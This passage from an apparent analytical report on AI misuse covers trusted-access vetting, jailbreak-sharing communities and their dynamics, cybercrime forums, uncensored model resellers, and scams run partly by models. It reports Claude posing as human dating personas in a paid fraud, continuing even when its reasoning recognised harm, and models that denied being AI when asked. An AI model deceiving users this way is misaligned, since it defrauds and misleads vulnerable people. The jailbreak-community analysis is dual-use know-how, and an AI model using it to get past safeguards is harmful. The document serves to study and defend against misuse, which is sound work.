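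These promises address the concern that Anthropic might reuse the data, but a breach at Persona is still possible. Users also give up anonymity, which can matter to someone asking about an illness or reporting an employer. Checking only accounts with signs of abuse exposes fewer people to these risks, but an honest customer may still have to hand over a passport because their network connection looks suspicious.

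### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI started its trusted access programme for computer security in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a successful identity check and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the identity check includes a government ID and know-your-customer checks like those banks use. Applicants under 18 cannot join, and Daybreak is not available in every region. Organisations apply separately, and OpenAI asks them for a contact person, their professional use case and how they plan to use the access.

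The table shows what each tier adds, according to OpenAI.

| Approval | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Not included |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | Not included |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

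The usage policy still applies to approved users. The system can also block a request from them that looks offensive or is too ambiguous, or send it to another model.

The security key protects against stolen passwords. It holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief with only the password cannot sign in. It does not stop an approved user from misusing the access, and it does not protect the API keys that software uses. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI adds a list of approved network addresses, so a copied API key alone should not be enough to get access.

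Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly reduces safeguards for defensive security work. It first covered some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams can now also apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.1.

There is little direct evidence on how well these programmes select people. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It apologised but did not say what had gone wrong or whether anyone had misused the access. The episode shows that verification can fail without anyone noticing at first, though a company can later find and reverse faulty approvals.

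The record of the restricted models is somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic describes a criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, partly by attacking companies that work with AI developers, and failed each time. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September account, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models. Fable is open to the public, so vetting cannot be the main explanation for its record. It had also been available for only about three months, and that short time and strong classifiers may explain as much as vetting does.

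### Trusted access for biology

Biology programmes focus more on institutions. To use OpenAI's main models for biology with fewer restrictions, an organisation must prove its identity and show that the research fits its mission. The application form in OpenAI's terms also covers channels for reporting misconduct, insider controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Approved uses include developing vaccines, analysing genomes and supporting laboratory research.

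OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, more tightly. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released it to selected enterprise customers, who had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government.

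Neither company reports how often its reviewers reject a dangerous project or approve one by mistake. Users of the virologists' platform included working scientists at real institutions, and research on viruses would fit the mission of a virology institute, so they might have met several of OpenAI's requirements. A reviewer would have had to reject them because of their country, the military connection or the research itself.

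An applicant's honest answers may not reveal a weapons programme either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. A researcher like this could have applied for trusted access and sincerely described a peaceful purpose.

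These programmes are therefore better at establishing who is accountable than what they intend. A verified organisation has a known identity, a person responsible for access, and a duty to report misuse. Like flags sent to the customer, these measures help against a thief or a rogue employee, but much less when the organisation's leaders direct the harmful work.

### Keeping records and sharing findings

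Verification can't show what a customer does later, but records such as those Anthropic keeps for 30 days can. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping that one gets through. The series is easy to recognise even though each attempt may look minor.

The virologists' platform is good evidence that missing records matter. After the ban, its users still reached Claude through partners with zero retention, while the developers' conversations on other accounts revealed much of what they were doing. But the September cases do not test the 30-day rule itself, because it covers only the most capable models and nearly all the cases involved weaker ones.

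PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic spent hundreds of hours working with customers on its alternative to the rule, which lets the customer store the records and review the flags itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle the alerts. The alternative moves the privacy risk away from Anthropic, but the alerts protect people only if someone at the customer reads them.

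Companies also warn each other about misuse. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's services after earlier enforcement. Anthropic used the tip to find and ban an account in Kenya that was producing batches of 50 political posts designed to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens. The campaign had reached no real audience, so the ban probably prevented little harm.

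Anthropic shared information in the other direction when it found operations that used several companies' models for different jobs. OpenAI says it publishes its own cases to help the industry and wider society better identify such threats. The main weakness of a ban is that it applies at only one company, and warning other companies can get around that.

Companies mostly share the findings of their investigations. This does not help with people who divide a project between different companies' models so that no company has enough evidence to start an investigation. Pooling raw conversations would help to catch them, but it would also expose many innocent customers' work to another company. Sharing findings is a reasonable compromise, although it helps more with known offenders than with new ones.

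### Who is shut out, and who goes elsewhere

Restrictions also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Fable 5's fallbacks on questions about biology, chemistry and security angered AI researchers when the model launched, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but the special access programme accepts only selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI.

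Such conditions favour large organisations. A university can appoint someone to watch for insider threats, but a scientist who works alone has no colleagues to monitor and no institution to confirm the purpose of the work. Honest, competent people can also be ineligible because of their nationality or location. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it limited the model to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to include others.

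Country bans have the same effect on a larger scale. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Banning all of them would mostly stop harmless work. Anthropic's argument about dual-use work could justify such a ban for research on dangerous viruses, but it is much weaker for the rest of biology.

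NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching the controls to the risk of each tool and maintaining fair access for researchers. Under this approach, a program that predicts the shape of a harmless enzyme would need few checks or none, and the strictest checks would apply only to tools that could help create a dangerous organism. This would help many of the people who can't get through a single demanding application process. General-purpose models are harder to classify by risk, because the same model can do both harmless and dangerous work.

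The other main objection is that harmful users will go elsewhere, and some do. The virologists' platform used a competitor's model, and Lakana 360 runs on local models. Researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's safeguards made their attempts less effective. They moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

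Users who switch models because of a restriction lose capability if the alternative is worse. Zhipu's researchers wanted Fable's abilities and had to settle for those of other models. Switching cancels the benefit of a restriction only if the restricted model offers little uplift over the best model still available to the user.

Open-weight models limit how large that uplift can be, because anyone with suitable computers can run them without an account. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could reduce it further. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of those answers concern either subject. The distilled model does not inherit the stronger model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and gives no figures for this finding, but it is plausible because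 better general reasoning helps with most technical work. If a company releases such a model for download, a person who was refused trusted access can run it on their own computer, and no developer can ban them.

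## Communities that share jailbreaks

When a guarded model refuses a request, the user can switch to an open-weight model or try a jailbreak that a stranger has found. Jailbreak communities are groups that look for such inputs and share them through forums, chat servers and websites. Their help may let people who could not get past the refusals alone use the model for harm.

### What a community adds to one user

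A person working alone has to find a jailbreak, then find another when the developer blocks the first. In a community, many people search at once, and everyone can use what one of them finds. Members also report which jailbreaks work, so others can skip the ones that don't.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak prompts between early 2023 and 2024. People uploaded prompts, the site published them after a brief check, and logged-in users voted them up or down. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could lose its place at the top of the list. Visitors could copy the top prompt without knowing why it worked.

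If a jailbreak lasts *L* days and the next one then takes an average of *G* days to find, a working jailbreak is available for *L* / (*L* + *G*) of the time. The same formula applies to a banned user's access to accounts.

If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of finding one on any given day, and they share everything they find, then

*G* = 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

The table compares one person with a community of 200, assuming that each jailbreak lasts seven days.

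| One person's daily chance of finding a jailbreak | Average search, alone | Average search, 200 people | Time with a working jailbreak, alone | Time with a working jailbreak, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | 1.2 days | 7% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 days | 51 days | 0.07% | 12% |

In the first row, the model usually resists a lone user but almost never resists the community. In the second row, jailbreaks are 100 times harder to find, and even the community usually has none. A developer that tests a model against individual attackers therefore also needs to consider how many people will pool their attempts.

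This calculation overstates the community's advantage in two ways. Members copy each other's ideas, so 200 of them search less widely than 200 strangers would. Publicity also shortens *L*, because the developer can read the forum and can easily recognise the same text arriving from many accounts, which is how the cross-account monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues caught people testing jailbreaks. Anyone who finds a good jailbreak therefore has a reason to share it with only a few people.

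### Jailbreak sharing in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed early study of communities that share jailbreaks. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. A few people can thus provide much of a community's continuity, while many others contribute a single idea or a comment on whether a jailbreak works.

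Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts into 131 families. The 11 largest families lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts each. The others, about 91% of the total, lasted 42 days on average and involved about two accounts each. The researchers suggest that people spread and adapted the prompts that worked, and that the rest soon disappeared.

Jailbreak prompts generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, however, websites contributed over three quarters of new jailbreaks. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

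In the study, the researchers used 55 prompts from the largest jailbreak families to ask GPT-3.5 questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. The model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, 68.5% with an average one and 99.8% with the best. A newcomer who picked one of these prompts at random would have raised the rate by 27.5 percentage points on average, compared with almost 59 for the community's best prompt.

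After OpenAI responded with an update in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But the replacement process continued, since altering the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. All these models are now long out of date, so the figures help explain how communities worked but are of little use in judging current safeguards.

### Whether shared prompts still work

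Later studies found much lower success rates. In *PrompTrend* (2025), jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. Of all the jailbreaks, 42.9% first appeared on Discord. The earlier study, which found a 68.5% success rate, tested different prompts on different models, so better safeguards may explain only part of the drop to 2.8%.

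A safeguard that lets through only 2.8% of jailbreak attempts still offers limited protection against a group. If 100 members each tried a different prompt, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. The real chance is lower because many shared prompts are variants of each other, and blocking one often blocks the rest.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) is more optimistic about defence. It found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that models' answers became less toxic over time. It concludes that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become in practice, and that defences are improving faster than attacks. It also warns that academic research may be the only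 source of novel, complex jailbreaks, so publishing one could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

That conclusion may be too strong. Simple attempts can still be effective, and a community needs only a few inventive members if the rest copy them. Forum evidence from 2026 also suggests that jailbreaks have become more elaborate as simpler ones have stopped working.

### Cybercrime forums since ChatGPT

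Much of that evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. The search returned 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025.

The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen to cover a range of topics, and 2,603 that a language model picked out as relevant to AI-assisted programming. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model's selection alone would have made discussions of programming look far more common than they were. Other uses were much more widespread in the random threads.

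Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures. In the "stand-alone complex", criminals can buy a package that automates most of a gang's work, so one person can run an operation that used to need many. In "vibercrime", coding assistants let more people into cybercrime and save skilled people some time, but the business stays much the same. They found traces of both. Most of the AI use they observed was in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little per attempt, such as spam websites and romance scams.

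#### The decline of "Dark AI"

The researchers use "Dark AI" to mean chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals as free of safeguards. The sellers often claim to have retrained the model on hacking material. Until late 2024, they advertised new chatbots on most of the major forums. Many forum members asked for free access or speculated about how the products would change hacking. Few described using them successfully, and many complained that the code didn't work without expert help.

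When the apparent developers of one well-known product withdrew it, they called it nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT, said that it ran on a small open-weight model, and blamed the media for exaggerating it. Discussion of such products has declined since early 2024, and forum members have mostly turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that Dark AI was mostly a shared pastime. Beginners enjoyed getting a chatbot to discuss forbidden subjects, much as earlier beginners had enjoyed installing hacking tools they rarely used. Beginners also wanted to learn with other people, so a chatbot was a poor substitute for the forum.

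#### Jailbreaks that last days

The early successes with mainstream models didn't last either. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. They described the Chinese model DeepSeek as less strictly guarded than its American rivals. Some turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because developers can't update copies already downloaded. But these models were slower, needed powerful computers and gave worse results.

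Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse harder, even though people can get round them. If each jailbreak lasts a week, someone running a fraud on a jailbroken model for a year would need about 52. A skilled group may manage that, but it is a lot of trouble for a scheme that earns a few hundred dollars a week. The researchers add that safeguards alone cannot deter motivated attackers.

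In 2023, one seller on the forums charged a dollar a picture for fake nude images of real women, which suggests that many buyers could not easily make the images themselves. In early 2026, the image generator in xAI's Grok let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people without a jailbreak. The researchers suggest tracking the prices sellers charge for such services as a measure of how well safeguards work.

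Friction matters most for requests that a model would refuse. The skilled forum members who benefited from AI mostly used it for generic programming, which needed no jailbreak. Blocking every shared jailbreak would therefore do little to stop this use.

#### Novices and skilled users

The forums contain little sign that AI has turned beginners into capable hackers. Members reported that users needed to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. When beginners posted their attempts to build criminal tools with a chatbot, more experienced members often mocked them. A chatbot added little for beginners because they already had an easier option, the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. This is roughly what we would expect from the definition of uplift. Controlled trials of novices have also produced modest or mixed results on practical tasks.

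Skilled members saved time on tasks such as looking up error messages, though they spent some of that time checking the model's code. The researchers found no credible reports of forum members using models to discover new weaknesses in software. Members asked for and shared jailbreaks, but the researchers found no community that worked together on prompts for malicious software.

### What changed in 2026

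Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them for the update. The main change was that forum members began using Claude widely for programming in January, around the same time as the legitimate software industry. They still used it mainly to write ordinary code that supported an illegal business.

Beginners continued to struggle and complained that their projects had become too tangled to maintain. Many people announced a finished program and then found that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers think AI-assisted programming brings little extra profit because competitors have it too. Prices for programming work on the forums fell, and some members described taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud.

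Interest in jailbreaks remained high, but the methods became more elaborate, which the researchers attribute to fairly successful work by AI companies. Members also asked for new services, such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to images. Scams against forum members increased too, often through fake offers of access to Claude.

Agents mostly handled tedious maintenance and controlled fake social media accounts. The researchers found no major disruption of hacking by mid-2026, and their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". But they worry that AI could push unemployed programmers into crime, which they suggest may turn out to be its most important effect on the underground.

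### What public forums leave out

These findings describe forums that anyone can join. The study doesn't cover state hackers or serious organised crime, and it includes little about invitation-only groups. Companies' own misuse reports, which draw on private records, describe larger effects among some of these actors.

People who succeed may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful discovery would normally lead someone to sell tools, guides or services, and they found no such market for the more technical uses. This is a good argument about methods that earn more when many people buy them, but it is weaker for jailbreaks, which lose their value when they become public. The evidence from 2023 shows that some users deliberately kept theirs private.

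The estimate that jailbreaks work for "a few days or a week" may apply only to those that reach the forums. It comes from members' complaints, and the researchers did not measure how long each jailbreak worked. A private jailbreak could last much longer, though it would help fewer people.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) also supports this general picture. It examined fraud discussions on Dread, a dark web forum, and divided them by stage of the crime. AI came up mostly where people discussed tools and skills. There were only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events in the stages of carrying out a fraud and extracting the money. The study found only partial support for the common claim that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. However, it has the same limitation, because people carrying out a fraud have good reasons not to post about it.

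### Hobbyists and the dispute over Fable 5

Many people who share jailbreaks don't intend to commit crimes. Some enjoy the puzzle, some want a reputation, and others want to show that a company's safety claims are exaggerated. They usually publish what they find, which alerts the developer but also gives criminals a chance to use the jailbreak before the developer fixes it.

One of the best-known hobbyists, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the examples concerned hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) disagreed, saying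 the restriction on helping with cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. If the word covers any answer the model should have refused, a single screenshot may be enough to prove one. Showing that the model has become more dangerous requires more evidence, because the answer must also be correct and provide real uplift.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, partly so that companies and governments can discuss them in the same terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how discoverable the jailbreak is. Communities matter most for discoverability. Once a jailbreak that only one expert could find is on a popular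 forum, everyone can find it easily, so its severity can rise without any change to the model or the prompt.

### Paid testers and bug bounties

Developers also pay people to look for jailbreaks and report them privately. The testing company Gray Swan runs a public contest platform called the Arena, where participants try to make models break their rules. Its chat community has about 15,000 members, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

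When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could break some Chinese open models within minutes. Skilled contestants needed many hours to break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but usually managed it within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become much more robust since then. Fewer people now have both the skill and the motivation to test leading models, and the company has had to work to keep its community engaged.

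The Arena's largest contest, in autumn 2026, offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It tested how well agents resist prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in what they read. Participants work in simulated environments and must supervise the agents they test. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. In private contests, vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes work with unguarded models.

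A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws. Anthropic has run one with HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes, for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. A universal jailbreak works on many different questions. With Fable 5, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, this one for jailbreaks related to hacking. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now pays up to that amount for exceptional critical findings in its general bounty programme.

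In the formula above, a private report reduces *L*, and a flaw fixed before release never reaches the community. Bounties can attract hobbyists who would otherwise have published their findings for free. They are less attractive to someone who can profit from a jailbreak for months, and they offer nothing to people who want the harmful answer itself.

### Sellers of unguarded access

Sellers earn money by saving customers the work of finding jailbreaks themselves. A developer can act against a seller who depends on its model, but can do much less about one who runs an open-weight model.

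Kriminal is a subscription chatbot that appears to resell jailbroken access to Grok. Todd reports this finding, by the security company ThreatDown, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Kriminal advertises on the open web, shows up in Google's results and has five price levels. Grok's developer could disrupt the service by blocking the jailbreak or closing the accounts behind it, as other developers do with unauthorised resellers.

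Luciferus is probably the second kind. An account on the Exploit forum advertised it in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, for $35 to $75 a month, though the product's website listed lower prices. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have its own model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

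Such a service doesn't depend on a jailbreak of somebody else's product, so it can outlast many rounds of fixes. Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a program that would let an intruder control another person's computer, and received source code with an explanation. Sophos concluded that services like this lower the barriers to cybercrime. But it did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus answers malicious requests, not that its answers are useful. Hughes and colleagues caution that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats.

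The renewed advertising is compatible with the decline of Dark AI, because new products can appear while overall interest falls. Open-weight models have also improved since the early products failed, so those failures are not a reliable guide to what current products can do.

### Closing the places where people share

Platforms draw fewer distinctions than AI developers do between people who jailbreak models for amusement or research and people with harmful projects. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users, up from about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues studied it two years earlier. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, and gave members no warning. The ban removed the forum for both groups, and displaced members soon gathered on Discord.

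New terms for the social network X took effect on 15 January 2026. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, they count "jailbreaking" as misuse, which the 2024 terms did not. X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only additional prohibitions against interfering with its services. PiunikaWeb says that users who break the rule could lose their accounts, and that GitHub has been removing collections of jailbreaks.

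Closing a large public forum makes jailbreaks harder for casual users to find and disrupts the voting and commenting that identify the best ones. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier research on police action against services that sell attacks on websites. That research found that repeated closures raised costs even though new services kept appearing. The same could be true of jailbreak forums.

A public jailbreak forum also helps developers, who can read it and fix what they find. In 2023, jailbreaks that began on Discord took longer to reach other platforms than those that began elsewhere. If closing a forum sends its most committed members into private groups, they may have fewer jailbreaks, but ones that last longer. Closing the forum probably helps against large numbers of people with little skill or patience, who would not follow the community to a private server. But it could make a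 small, capable group harder to stop, because the developer would no longer see jailbreaks the group would have posted publicly.

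## Fraud run by people and models together

On cybercrime forums, AI use is most common in fraud and similar schemes that already relied on automation. Models suit fraud because much of the work is writing messages. A typical scam has five steps: the scammers find targets, contact them, build trust, get them to pay, and turn the payment into money they can spend. Models can now do most of the work in the first three steps, while people mostly handle the last two.

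### Who does what in a scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes this division of work in romance-baiting scams. A scammer poses online as a friend or partner for weeks, then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors who had worked under threat in compounds in Southeast Asia.

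In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% managed the division, ran its technology, took the victims' money and laundered it. Once a victim trusted a worker, the worker had to hand the conversation to a senior specialist. Insiders thought the final stage was too important to automate, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

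The researchers asked about AI in 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, a translation or a polished version of their own draft. No one described a model running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model.

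The table combines these interviews with the cases and experiments described below.

| Step | What models do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Search for personal details and suggest how to aim ads | Deciding who is worth pursuing |
| First contact | Write ads, texts and opening messages, or reply as a chatbot | Buying ads and the identities behind fake profiles |
| Building trust | Translate, draft replies or run whole conversations | Live video calls and supervision |
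| Payment | Draft and translate demands for money | Judging how much to ask for and overcoming resistance |
| Cashing out | Help with bookkeeping | Controlling the accounts and laundering the money |

### A dating network with three AI personas for each person

A Chinese app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 automated much more of the trust building. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people.

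The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Someone who sent a message every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960 a day, so the studio would have needed roughly 175 full-time workers to do the same by hand.

The apps targeted users in the United States. Users swiped through profiles that included about three AI personas for every real person, and had no way to tell them apart. Matches and messages used up an allowance, which users could refill by buying in-app coins. The studio could therefore make money from the conversations without persuading anyone to make one large payment.

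The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main job was to convince sceptical users that the app was genuine. A small AI model from another company gave the workers three suggested replies to each message, and they tapped one. If a worker answered first, the software held back Claude's automatic reply.

The studio used other companies' models to score faces for attractiveness, check photos and voices, and edit profile pictures. Its own software faked likes and profile visitors, and played recorded "video" when no worker was free. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

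This is a clear example of a hybrid actor because Claude could not appear on a live video call and the workers could not have kept up thousands of conversations at once. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income or its users' losses, so the scale of the deception is much better documented than the financial harm.

### Why no single exchange revealed the deception

The studio's instructions told each persona never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages. According to Anthropic, the instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Characters in such an app may also be told to stay in role, but its users know they are talking to a bot.

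GTG-15001 was deceptive because the studio told users that everyone was human and charged them to talk. Neither fact appeared in the conversations. A reviewer who read one exchange would have seen a character flirting with a willing adult, and would have needed to check the advertising and the payment system to recognise the fraud.

In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, and Claude still answered in persona. In some of these exchanges, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude lacked context in these cases, but it also failed to act on the evidence it had.

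As a safeguard, developers could make models admit that they are AI whenever someone sincerely asks, whatever the operator's instructions. Developers would not need to know anything about the operator's business to do this. When Gressel and colleagues told three models from 2025 or earlier to pass as human and then repeatedly asked whether they were AI, none admitted it.

This rule would spoil some harmless role-play. A studio could also pass difficult questions to a gig worker, but it would then need many more workers and lose much of the saving from automation.

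Content filters have the same difficulty as human reviewers. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that ended before anyone asked for money. Filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of them, always for the wrong reason, such as treating affectionate teasing as harassment. By contrast, Meta's filter caught 97.6% of a set of fake tax demands, which are full of threats and urgency. The filters checked one message at a time, so these results do not show how well a monitor that reads all the messages in a relationship would do.

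### Scam centres that use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scams that very likely originated in Cambodia. OpenAI calls the main stages of a scam the ping (first contact), the zing (provoking strong emotion) and the sting (taking money).

The first scam, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads for a fake dating agency and aimed them at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the target wanted to meet, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers and automated replies continued the conversation.

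The receptionist persona then handed the target to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of paid tasks. Each task cost him more than the last, and one was to pay a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, which they called the "kill". Once he had paid as much as he could, they blocked him.

The scammers also ran much of their business through ChatGPT. They used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI could therefore learn far more about the operation than from the flirtatious messages alone.

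The second scam, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as at least six fictitious law firms, as well as real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the money. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and make them sound like an American lawyer's. They also used it to make fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. Victims had to pay in advance, such as through a 15% "service fee".

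Judging by what the scammers typed, Date Bait may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and the scammers may have exaggerated in reports to their bosses. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason Date Bait reached its victims, so AI-written text alone does not explain the scam's success.

In October 2025, OpenAI described another network, probably also in Cambodia, that sent bulk text messages inviting Americans to join WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined soon saw about half a dozen people discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese at once. The "expert" eventually suggested that the newcomer invest too.

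After WhatsApp banned the groups, the network used ChatGPT to write an excuse claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. The model replaced several translators or fluent speakers in this scam but did not change the basic trick. In most of the scams OpenAI disrupted in 2025, it likewise found that scammers had fitted AI into their existing methods.

### The break-even success rate

Even if AI leaves the trick unchanged, it can make more people worth targeting. Let *c* be the cost of pursuing one target and *g* the average gain from each victim who pays. If a share *s* of targets pay, the average profit per target is *sg* − *c*. The scam breaks even when

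*s* = *c* / *g*.

Suppose a scammer gains $2,000 from each victim who pays. If pursuing each target costs $20, the scammer needs one in 100 to pay to break even. If a model cuts the cost to $0.50, one in 4,000 is enough. A scam that fools one person in 1,000 would lose an average of $18 per target at the old cost and make $1.50 at the new one.

The scammer could therefore profit from targeting people who are much harder to fool, or profit even when safeguards stop most attempts. Poor messages can be profitable for the same reason. If a model's messages succeed half as often as a person's but cost a fortieth as much, each success costs the scammer a twentieth as much.

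Costs do not always fall this far. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied exploited trafficked people, so their labour was already very cheap. The specialists who take the money also cost something, so *g* has to be what remains after paying them. If models bring in more trusting victims than the specialists can handle, the specialists' time limits how many victims can be defrauded.

### Experiments with phishing emails

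Phishers pose as a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or give away a password. In spear phishing, they tailor each message to its recipient, which used to take too much work to do for thousands of people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do this work, using 101 volunteers divided into four groups.

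| Who produced the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, as a control | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
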